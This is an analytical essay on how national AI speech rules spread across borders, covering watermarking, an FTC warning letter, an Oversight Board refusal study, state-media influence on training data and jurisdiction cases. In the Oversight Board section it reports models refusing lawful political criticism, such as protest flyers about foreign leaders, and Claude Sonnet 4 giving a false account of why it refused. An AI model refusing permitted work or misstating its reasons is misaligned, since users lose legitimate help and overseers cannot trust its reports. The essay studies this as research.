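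California's marking duties cover images, video and audio, so they don't account for the text watermark, though Mondaq's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* notes that transparency rules took effect in the state in the same week. European law may still not be the whole explanation.

OpenAI responded differently to the same duty. It signed the code but held off on watermarking ChatGPT's text, citing false positives and competitive risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026). In the example's terms, OpenAI seems to have put *L* much higher than Anthropic did. The law gives companies extra time for systems launched before August 2, so waiting was not necessarily a breach. Still, the two companies have similar products and faced the same rule and code, and only Anthropic immediately applied the rule outside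 the EU.

### Why marks spread more easily than opinions

A duty to mark text is easy to apply abroad because readers cannot see the mark, and Anthropic maintains that it doesn't change the meaning or quality of a reply. Some customers do object, including writers who have complained that their own work could pick up a mark after AI proofreading. But a chatbot that refused to discuss immigration would bother many more people, and they would notice immediately.

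Marked text is also acceptable almost everywhere, since no large market is known to ban the marks. A developer can therefore follow the EU rule without breaking US or Chinese law. Developers often have no such safe choice when a model answers political questions. The marking duty also applies in the same way to recipes and election coverage, whereas a developer that adopts a government's view of history has to apply it subject by subject.

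A chatbot's opinions are also easier to confine to one country. If a state cares only about what its own residents read in a chatbot, and not about where the text goes afterwards, the developer usually needs to know only the user's location.

Some European speech rules have nevertheless spread. In 2016 Facebook, Google and other companies agreed with the Commission on a code of conduct against illegal hate speech. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the companies applied it worldwide. Few customers would have left because racist abuse was removed, so *L* was probably small. The companies also acted together, so none lost users to a more permissive rival in the group.

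For social networks, *L* also included the cost of people to review posts. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators in 2021, and a network needs roughly proportionally more moderators as its users increase. Once a model has learned to refuse a request, it can do so a billion times at almost no extra cost. Restrictions on chatbots could therefore spread more cheaply than restrictions on social networks did, if customers don't object to them.

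### The FTC chairman's letter

Bradford thought governments with laxer rules could do little about the Brussels effect. Adopting even stricter rules would only move them further from what they wanted, and sanctions or international institutions would help them only imperfectly. The US government has since tried threatening companies for following foreign rules in the US.

On August 21, 2025, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies. The FTC's published list of recipients includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and X, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Ferguson objected to the EU's Digital Services Act and to two British laws, one on online safety and one on investigatory powers. He described the Brussels effect without using the name, writing that foreign governments might count on companies to simplify their work by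 "applying uniform policies across jurisdictions."

The letter, which the FTC published, makes two arguments under Section 5 of the FTC Act. On deception, Ferguson wrote that Americans do not expect a company to censor them to please a foreign power, so a company that does this may mislead them, especially without a prominent notice. On unfairness, he argued that it "might be an unfair practice" to apply foreign speech requirements to people outside the country that made them.

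The unfairness argument is the bigger threat to uniform policies. A company can answer a charge of deception by telling its users what it does and why. If the practice is unfair, a notice may not be enough, and the company might have to treat Americans differently from Europeans. But unfairness is harder to prove. Under the FTC Act, the agency has to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Users who dislike one chatbot's refusals can often avoid them by switching to another.

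The letter adds a cost to the uniform policy in the worked example. Suppose the developer sees a 10 percent chance of an FTC case that would cost it €150 million (again an invented figure) in legal fees, lost business and redesign. The expected cost is €15 million, so the uniform policy is now the cheapest option only if *L* + 15 is less than both *F* and *E*.

| Invented EU rule | Uniform policy before the letter (€ million) | Uniform policy after the letter (€ million) | EU version (€ million) | Choice after the letter |
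|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an invisible mark in text | 8 | 8 | 30 | Uniform policy |
| Refuse certain insults | 20 | 35 | 30 | EU version |
| Give no opinions on political questions | 80 | 95 | 30 | EU version |

The developer's choice changes only for the rule on insults. The letter adds no obvious cost to the rule requiring a mark, since a mark doesn't censor anyone, and the developer had already decided to apply the rule on political opinions only in Europe. For the rule on insults, about a one-in-fifteen chance of being taken to court would be enough to make a separate version cheaper. The letter therefore mainly affects mild restrictions, which companies might otherwise have applied to everyone for convenience. Americans would then see fewer refusals that stem from European rules, and developers would have to check users' locations more carefully.

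The expected cost of an FTC case can matter even if the agency never brings one. In *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, Ridgway, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advised clients to be cautious about uniform policies on content and data security. They also recommended telling American users when a change results from a foreign government's actions, after checking whether the foreign law forbids this disclosure.

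A letter from the chairman is only a warning that creates no new legal duty and imposes no fine. To act on it, the Commission would have to vote to bring a case, and its arguments would have to survive court review. A first breach of Section 5 usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company then breaks the order. The FTC would also need to show that a company changed its policy because of a foreign government. Ferguson's letter covers even the "expected demands" of foreign powers. A company could reply that it adopted the policy because its customers and advertisers prefer it. It could also raise the First Amendment objection that critics make to the FTC's 2026 proposal.

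An older dispute over aviation suggests that such pressure can work when a government backs it with more than a letter. Bradford used the EU's emissions trading scheme as an example of a rule that is hard to divide. Airlines had to buy permits for a whole flight from San Francisco to London, although only 9 percent of the emissions occurred in EU airspace. In 2012, after protests from the United States, China, India and others, the EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents. Congress also passed a law that let the transport secretary bar American airlines from complying.

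### Could China or the United States export values in the same way?

When Bradford wrote, she thought China had a large market but not yet the regulatory experience to use it. China now has that experience in AI, with detailed tests and officials to run them. Foreign companies still have little reason to apply Chinese rules elsewhere. OpenAI would lose many customers if ChatGPT left out the Tiananmen protests for everyone, so *L* is very large. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this in 2022, because companies often already had separate products for China, as Apple does now. They thought it more likely that countries with similar political aims would copy Chinese rules.

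The comparison is different for exports by Chinese firms. A Chinese developer has to meet its own government's standard first. Since filters don't count towards the score, a freer version for foreigners needs separately tuned weights, and *F* is higher than the price of a filter. If the developer gives its model away for download, it also has little foreign revenue to lose. Such a developer has a reason to publish the restricted model everywhere, even if no Chinese official asks it to. Outsiders can then retrain the weights, as they did with DeepSeek-R1, so this kind of export is easier to undo than a rule that foreign companies build into their own products.

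The United States has an advantage because many leading developers are American. If a company tunes its main model to meet the neutrality principles for federal purchases, it may sell that model abroad unchanged, as long as foreign customers don't mind. Or it could make a separate version for federal agencies alone.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect American rules to be stricter than European ones. The newer American demands are strict, but about restrictions and hidden steering. Rules of this kind are hard to export through the market because, as under the *Hartford Fire* test, a developer can comply with both a ban in one country and a permission in another by obeying the ban. A developer that wants one lawful policy on Holocaust denial will follow the German ban everywhere, unless American law forbids its model from refusing.

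## Restrictions that cross borders without anyone's approval

A company that follows EU rules worldwide has made a decision, which it can explain and reverse. But chatbots also apply one country's limits on speech in other countries when, as far as anyone knows, nobody decided that they should. For example, someone in Brisbane who asks for a flyer against the king of Thailand may be refused, although the flyer is legal in Australia and no Australian body ever accepted Thailand's rules about its king.

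### The Oversight Board's test

The most direct evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the first study of language models by the Oversight Board, a group of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In March 2026 its researchers tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, through the interfaces that software companies use to build products on the models. They also switched off the cloud services' extra safety filters, so the results describe the models and not apps such as ChatGPT.

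The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. Freedom House, an American non-profit that rates political freedom, classes all five as "not free". For comparison, the Board chose Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each place, the researchers asked about a high office, a named leader, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. They made each of seven requests five times, and 13,524 of the 14,000 attempts produced a usable reply.

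| Requests | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A protest flyer criticizing the target, or a limerick satirizing it | 14% | 34% |
| A yes or no on whether the target has done a good job, deserves support or gives good reasons to protest | 41% | 41% |
| An argument that violence against the target is justified, or a limerick depicting or endorsing violence | 94% | 92% |

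Only the requests for criticism showed a clear gap in refusals. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places, with a margin of error from under 3 to 27. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but ten places are too few to measure its size well.

The average also hides large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks in eight of the ten.

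| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (the Board's short name for version 4.5) | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, all five against Thailand's King Vajiralongkorn and all five against the Saudi crown prince. It wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. If it had refused flyers about these five men at one common rate, this exact split would occur less than once in ten million times. Yet one of its refusals, about Turkey's president, included the false claim that the rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". The Board warns that a model's explanations of its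 own behaviour are unreliable.

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It does not punish criticism of its leaders, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests to criticize Taiwanese targets, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places.

The Board concludes that models extend restrictive laws to users in free countries, but its test supports this less firmly than the report suggests. A model reached in this way normally receives only the text of the request, not the user's internet address, and the flyer request began "There is a protest in" and the country's name. A model could reasonably assume the user was in Bangkok and might go to prison over the flyer. Models did refuse flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation, but a flyer is also closer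 to political action. Adding a sentence that places the user in Brisbane would show how much of the gap comes from a wrong guess about location.

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees, and it competes with the other five companies in the test. The Board says Meta had no role in the research, and Meta's own Llama model had one of the wider gaps. The Board could not determine why the gap exists, but it lists possible causes: biases in training data, later training, deliberate restrictions and combinations of these.

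### State media in the training data

Governments produce a lot of text, usually without a paywall, and some of it ends up in training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) traces the influence of such text through six studies, five of them about China. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and nearly 200,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

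They first looked for long overlaps between these articles and the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had apparently spread by copying, so a developer who excluded official websites would still train on most of this text.

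The training data of commercial models is secret, so the second study tested what the models had memorized. Given the first ten words of a 20-word phrase typical of the state articles, they completed it 3 to almost 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary phrases from the Chinese web. The models had probably seen such articles in training.

For the third study, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model answered, in Chinese, that China is an autocracy, while the version with the most scripted training answered that it is a democracy. This is the only one of the six studies that shows cause and effect, but it probably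 exaggerates the effect, because the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most.

The fourth study compared languages. The researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated each pair of answers into one language and asked nine assistants which was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by guessing. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions from real users. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition of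 democracy.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to more than 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government, compared with answers in English. This correlation could have other causes. For example, people in countries with less press freedom may write less critically for reasons of their own. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all.

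Companies had retired most of the models in the paper by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated their analyses on newer ones, including GPT-5.5. They report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings hold. They have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web* that the results are not evidence of AI companies currying favour with governments. But a government that reads the study will learn that publishing more text may influence the models.

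The effect is probably largest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media's share of web data is as high as 17.8 percent for Uyghur.

### Chinese models on Chinese politics

The origin of restrictions is more obvious in models from China, whose developers must satisfy a regulator before launching them. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and five models from Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT families. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages the government had blocked.

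CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that the Chinese models refused between 30 and 60 percent of the questions and the Western ones between 0 and 3 percent. Pan and Xu also found that the Chinese models' answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. The differences shrank on a set of 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or a different market cannot fully explain them. Pan and Xu drew up the questions in June 2023, and several of the models are now old.

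A comparison between developers can still confuse political restriction with general caution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by using requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, which belonged to China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the place was China, and they treated the foreign and invented places alike. They also refused more often when a request involved organizing people, even in support of the government.

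The same paper shows how much comparisons between groups of models can depend on which models are included. Liu and colleagues estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for equally harmful non-political ones. When they removed GPT-4o and Gemini from the American group, the estimate fell to −0.9 points.

The Oversight Board's figures suggest that Chinese models restrict criticism of other countries as well as China. China accounted for a fifth of the requests about restrictive countries, so a model that refused everything about China and nothing else would have refused about 20 percent of them. The two DeepSeek models refused 30 and 35 percent. DeepSeek-V3 refused to write a flyer against the Saudi government and cited Saudi law, though Chinese rules give developers no obvious reason to protect that government.

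### Where the refusals come from

Training data explains favourable answers better than it explains refusals. Extra state articles made Llama 2's answers friendlier to China, and nothing in that experiment suggests they made it refuse more. The Board also asked its questions in English, where the influence of Chinese or Thai state media should be weakest. But training data includes independent reporting too, and a model trained on many articles about Thais going to prison for insulting the king may have learned that the subject is dangerous, even without any state media.

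Many of the refusals are consistent with caution about legal risk. Almost every time Gemini 3 Pro handled a request about the kings of Thailand or Cambodia, its reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the offence of insulting a monarch. Of the 232 replies that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 percent mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of replies that advised against protesting in permissive countries. However, the refusals do not follow the law closely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against President Erdoğan, although Turkey punishes insults to him. The Claude models often refused to criticize leaders in Taiwan, where such criticism is legal.

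A third possible explanation is a general rule against mocking or attacking individuals, which a developer might adopt to keep its model out of politics. GPT-5.2 behaves as if it had some general rule, since it refused about a quarter of the requests concerning each kind of country. Such a rule can explain Claude Sonnet 4's refusals only in part, if at all, because it would have protected Trump as well as Xi.

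The most plausible explanation combines the first two. Models learn from the web which governments are dangerous to criticize, and post-training turns that association into refusals by rewarding careful answers. This would explain why two Gemini models can differ completely, if Google tuned them differently. It remains a guess because the Board saw only the models' outputs, but small changes to the requests would test it.

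| Change to the request | If training data is the cause | If legal caution is the cause | If a general rule is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in Thai instead of English | Answers favour the king more | Little change | No change |
| State that the user is in Brisbane | No change | Fewer refusals | No change |
| Replace Thailand with an invented kingdom that has the same law | Refusals disappear | Refusals continue | Refusals continue, with or without the law |
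| Ask about an institution instead of a person | No consistent change | No consistent change | Fewer refusals |

The Board's requests named both people and institutions, so it already has the data for the last test, but it did not analyse the difference. The developers could run a better test by comparing each model before and after post-training.

### Approval and territory

Thailand can affect the answer a user gets in Brisbane even if each state approves a model only for its own users and claims no authority abroad. The formal test for conflicts does not detect this effect because Thailand makes no claim in Australia. The user doesn't get the flyer, even though the two states' requirements do not conflict and Australia may have approved the model.

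Separate national versions do not remove this influence if the caution is in the weights they all share. Australians would still encounter it even if Thailand had its own version.

Notices are hard to provide too. The Board wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer and to name the country. OpenAI has similarly promised to explain omissions. But a developer can't provide an accurate notice unless it has traced the refusal and knows that a law caused it.

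Some of the influence depends on the language people use rather than the country they live in. A Uyghur speaker in Munich lives under German law, but a model that answers in Uyghur draws on web data that includes a large share of state media, presumably most of it Chinese. German officials who tested the model in German would probably miss the effect.

A state that wants its approval to cover such restrictions would have to test for them by giving the model the same request about its own leaders and about foreign ones, in each language its residents use. The Board's test with flyers and limericks took only 400 requests per model, so cost is no obstacle. A regulator could then make equal treatment a condition of approval without deciding what caused the difference, or whether a foreign restriction that nobody imposed on purpose can ever be legitimate.

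## Whose approval prevails in law

Suppose the invented kingdom that bans satire of its king everywhere and the federation that forbids chatbots to refuse requests for it both take the same developer to court. Each court applies its own country's law and finds against the developer, and no higher court can decide which order the developer must follow.

Within a federation, a higher court can decide which government's law prevails. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, which is why the Federal Trade Commission can argue that its statute overrides Colorado's. Germany's constitution also puts federal law above state law. The EU's Court of Justice has held since 1964 that EU law takes precedence over its members' national laws, although the EU is not a federation.

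International law has few rules for deciding which state's law prevails over another's. The UN Charter overrides other treaties, and no state may lawfully practise genocide or slavery, but neither rule determines whether China's rules on the 1989 protests prevail over Germany's. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority, so a developer could not bring a case there. States could agree on a ranking by treaty, but they have not done so for the values of AI models.

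### Grounds for claiming authority

International law loosely limits when a state may apply its rules to a company abroad. The oldest ground for jurisdiction is territory, which covers conduct inside the state's borders. A state can also claim jurisdiction over conduct elsewhere that has effects inside its borders. The American claim against the London reinsurers in *Hartford Fire* rested on such effects. Nationality gives a state authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they are.

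The classic case is *The Lotus* (1927), from the court that preceded the International Court of Justice. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch when his ship reached Istanbul. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court held that a state has wide freedom to apply its law to events abroad but may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, so it normally has to enforce that law at home.

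An American company might train a model in Texas, run it on servers in Ireland and serve a user in Mumbai who asks for a map of India. Indian law makes it a crime to publish a map of the country that differs from the official survey, so it matters where the model draws the border in Kashmir.

| Ground | United States (training) | Ireland (hosting) | India (use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | The training run and the staff who carry it out | The computing of each reply, and any stored logs | The map on the user's screen |
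| Effects | Little, unless the map reaches Americans | Little, unless the map reaches Irish readers | The map's influence on Indian readers, wherever the server is |
| Nationality | The company, in every country where it operates | A local subsidiary, if one runs the servers | The user, if Indian, even on a trip abroad |

All three countries have some legal basis for jurisdiction, and international law does not rank those bases. In practice, India's claim over the reply is hard to dispute because territory and effects both support it. Its claim over the training is much weaker, since the training took place in Texas and the same weights also serve users in Canada. Ireland has full authority over the machines but little interest in a map sent to Mumbai. If Ireland tried to control the work, the company could move it to another data centre.

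Lawmakers sometimes use access to their domestic market to regulate decisions that companies made abroad. Under the preamble of the EU's AI Act, developers who offer a model in the EU should follow EU copyright rules wherever they trained it. Australia's Online Safety Act applies to platforms that people can use in Australia even if the company is based elsewhere, as the legal journal Hearsay explains.

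### Comity

When more than one state has grounds to apply its law, a court may hold back out of respect for another state's law, a practice called comity. The US Supreme Court described it in *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895) as "neither a matter of absolute obligation" nor mere courtesy. It then refused to treat a French judgment as final, because French courts would not have done the same for an American one. Comity therefore depends on the discretion of a court that belongs to one of the competing states.

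Courts may show this respect by reading a vague statute as applying only within their own country, recognizing a foreign judgment about a debt, or declining to hear a case that another country's court is better placed to decide. They seldom enforce another country's punishments. Chief Justice Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825), "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." If Chinese officials fined an American developer over its chatbot's account of Tiananmen Square, and the developer had no property in China, a California court would be very unlikely to help them collect.

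### When a foreign state compelled the conduct

A company can also argue that a foreign government forced it to act. In 1970 a federal court in Delaware accepted this defence from oil companies that had refused to supply an American refiner because Venezuela had forbidden the sales. Under their 2017 guidelines, the US antitrust agencies accept the defence only if disobeying the order would have brought severe penalties and the company could obey it entirely within the foreign state's territory.

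Courts can struggle to establish what the foreign state ordered. When American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing export prices, the makers replied that Chinese law required it, and China's commerce ministry supported them. The US Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges should consider such a statement respectfully but need not accept it. In 2021 an appeals court examined the Chinese rules, concluded that they did compel the price-fixing, and threw out a judgment of about $147 million.

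If a Chinese developer offered Americans a chatbot that leaves out the 1989 protests and the FTC charged it with hidden steering, the developer might argue that Chinese regulators made it train the model that way. That defense would probably fail. China's Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't require the developer to use the same weights for Americans, even though a second version would cost more.

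An American developer in a Chinese court would do worse, because the First Amendment permits a frank answer but doesn't require one. A state that wants its freedoms to count in such disputes has to make them legal requirements. The EU has done this since 1996 with a regulation that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. The federation's ban on refusing satire works the same way.

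In a true conflict of this type, the 1987 edition of the *Restatement* suggests that a state should generally not forbid a company to do in another country what that country's law requires. Under that rule, the kingdom would have to accept satire written for users in the federation, but its judges have no duty to follow the *Restatement*.

### Four disputes over the internet

Courts have dealt with websites that are legal in one country and illegal in another for about 25 years. The first famous case began in 2000, when two French anti-racism groups sued Yahoo over Nazi items on its American auction site. A Paris court ordered the company to block users in France and set a fine of about $13,300 a day, according to Out-Law News. Experts consulted by the judge had estimated that Yahoo could recognize about 70 percent of French users by their internet address, and nearly 90 percent if it also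 asked visitors whose location was unclear for their nationality.

Yahoo sued the French groups in California rather than appeal in France, and in 2001 a federal judge ruled that American courts could not enforce the French orders. He accepted that France had "the sovereign right to regulate what speech is permissible in France", as quoted in EDRi's *French anti-hate groups win case against Yahoo*.

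Yahoo's victory ended in 2006, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the case by six votes to five in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme*. Three judges thought American courts had no authority over the French groups, and three others thought it was too early to decide the dispute. The court left open whether the First Amendment protects an American company against foreign orders that restrict speech abroad, and called such a right "uncertain", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court throws out Yahoo case over French Web restrictions* (2006). Yahoo had long since banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, and said the ban was unrelated to the French orders. France never imposed the fines, according to *Ninth Circuit En Banc Dismisses Yahoo! Case* (2006) on Opinio Juris, an international law blog.

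The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017). Equustek, a small technology firm in British Columbia, accused a former distributor of selling copies of its product. The distributor ignored court orders and left the province, so Equustek asked for an order against Google, which had done nothing wrong. By seven votes to two, the court upheld an order that Google remove the distributor's websites from its search results in every country. The majority reasoned that an order limited to Canada would not stop the harm, because most of the distributor's sales were elsewhere. They called the risk that Google would break another country's law "theoretical", and invited it to return to court if it could show a real conflict.

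Google sued in federal court in California and won within months. The judge relied on Section 230, an American statute that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others, and ruled that Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to change the order, but the judge refused in 2018. He reasoned that no American law obliged Google to list the distributor's websites, so it could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law. His reasoning follows the *Hartford Fire* test, this time against an American company, and the state that prohibited the conduct again prevailed.

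The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). Europeans can ask search engines to stop showing certain results about them, and CNIL, the French data protection authority, had fined Google €100,000 for not removing such results worldwide. The court held that EU law required Google to remove the results only from its versions for EU countries and to take measures that seriously discouraged Europeans from using the others. But it added that EU law did not forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020 because no French statute gave CNIL that power.

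The Australian case began with the live-streamed stabbing of a bishop in Sydney in April 2024. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered Meta and X to remove videos of the attack. According to *Global content orders* (2024), a legal analysis published by Bond University, Meta complied, but X only blocked the videos for users in Australia. The Commissioner objected that Australians could still watch them through a virtual private network. A Federal Court of Australia judge temporarily ordered X to comply, but in May refused to extend that order (*eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, 2024).

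The statute required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the videos. Justice Kennett accepted that X could reasonably have deleted all 65 links everywhere without breaking any law, but held that this was not the test. A worldwide order would have governed the conduct of an American company in the United States and in every country where it had servers, as well as its relations with users everywhere. A&O Shearman's *Australia cannot censor the global internet* explains that the judge saw this as a clash with comity. The Nightly's *Aussie internet cop can't police the global web* quotes him as writing that the notice would most likely "be ignored or disparaged in other countries". The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

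None of these courts denied that a country may control what its own residents see, but they disagreed about users elsewhere. The Canadian case concerned the sale of copied products, which, as the judges noted, most countries treat as wrong. The European and Australian cases concerned privacy and violent news footage, on which countries differ more. Value requirements for chatbots are usually more contested than any of these, so courts that follow this reasoning should limit such requirements to users at home.

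That prediction has limits. Kennett was interpreting a statute, and he wrote, in a passage quoted in Scoop's *Quixotic Regulation*, that a "clear expression of intention" from Parliament could have produced another result. The EU judges also left worldwide orders possible. All these courts sit in democracies, so their rulings are weak evidence of what a judge in Beijing or Riyadh would do.

### From web pages to trained models

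The compromise from the internet cases applies well to a chatbot's answers. Instead of blocking a page in Australia, the developer can filter or change replies for users there, since it knows at least roughly where each user is. If the model wrongly answers an Australian using a virtual private network, the developer would be in the same position as X.

An order against a model is harder to check. The Australian notice concerned 65 links, and anyone could open them to see whether X had complied. A court that ordered a developer to stop its model from praising a banned party could not list every answer to check, because users can ask in endless ways. Wang and colleagues note that evaluators of a system built for one job can define its inputs, measure its success and reproduce each other's results, but argue that these conditions do not hold for general-purpose models. A judge would probably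 have to set a pass rate, as the Chinese standard does, or order particular precautions.

The compromise fails for training data because a developer cannot change that data for one country without training another model. A court asked to order such a change must decide whether its order should apply worldwide. The Canadian judges decided that theirs should, but a court ordering a change to training data would not have the alternative of blocking only within its own country.

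Judges disagree about what a trained model contains. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (November 2025), the photo agency Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country. The High Court in London rejected this because the image model's weights did not store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorized German song lyrics, which the court counted as copies inside the model. The disagreement matters beyond copyright. If a model's weights contain illegal content, a state can object to the model itself whenever someone brings it into the country, even if a filter keeps the content from users.

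American developers also have less certain protection at home than Google had. Section 230 covers content supplied by others, and a chatbot's developer supplies the model that writes the answer. The First Amendment may not protect developers either. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in which a federal court declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The court took seriously the view that protected speech must come from a human who chose to express something. A developer asking an American court to shield its chatbot's answers from a foreign order would have to overcome that objection.

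### What a state can reach

*The Lotus* implies that a state's approval matters only as far as the state can enforce it at home. In August 2024, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had ordered X to suspend certain accounts threatened to arrest its local representative. X closed its Brazilian office, so the judge had the network blocked nationwide. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite company also controlled by Elon Musk, and took money from both firms to pay X's fines. X appointed a new representative, paid and blocked the accounts, and Brazilians could use it again in October. X had called the orders illegal, but it obeyed them without any foreign court being involved.

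| What the state can reach | What it can do | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Question, fine or arrest them | Close the local office |
| Assets and revenue | Fines, frozen accounts, blocked payments | Keep money elsewhere or give up the market |
| Network | Order internet providers to block the service | Users turn to virtual private networks |
| App stores | Order Apple or Google to remove the app | Offer a website or downloadable weights |
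| Chips | Refuse export licences, or attach conditions to them | Buy other chips, or rent computing elsewhere |

DeepSeek's case in Italy shows what happens when a state has few ways to enforce its orders against a developer. In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company how it handled Italians' personal data. According to the authority's statement, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had no known office in Italy, so a fine would have been hard to collect. But the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which cut off most new users. Italians could still download the model's weights, and no order to DeepSeek could change that. The dispute concerned privacy, but a dispute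 over a model's political answers would face the same obstacles.

Control over chips is potentially the strongest of these tools, and very few governments have it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that AI hardware is easy to detect and count, that suppliers can deny it to a buyer, and that few companies make it. They suggest chips that would run an AI agent only if an approved body had certified that the agent follows the law, much as the iPhone's hardware lets Apple decide which apps people can install. Such a chip would work the same way in every country, so the certifying body could have authority over users who have no say in it. No government is publicly known to have made chip exports conditional on a model's political values.

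In a true conflict, a company that cares only about money will break whichever law is cheaper to break. Suppose the developer earns €5 million a year in the kingdom, where it has no staff, and €2 billion in the federation, where it is headquartered. It will write the satire and, if necessary, leave the kingdom. If the kingdom instead bought €3 billion of services a year and the federation could fine the company only €50 million, the developer would probably refuse to write the satire, although neither law had changed.

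### An agent that has to choose the law

AI agents complicate this because they act, often in several countries within minutes. O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should require agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, above all in government work. Strictly speaking, an agent cannot currently break the law, because the law imposes duties on persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so. The proposal would therefore give agents legal duties without making them legal persons, an idea that Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines critically in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. Until a legislature imposes such duties, the user or the developer is responsible for what the agent does.

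An agent built this way still needs to know whose law to follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the options as the law of the place where the system operates, or where its servers, developer, deployer, user or the people it affects are located. The paper leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. It suggests that an agent could draw on location data, account information and contracts, and look up each country's rules in an up-to-date database.

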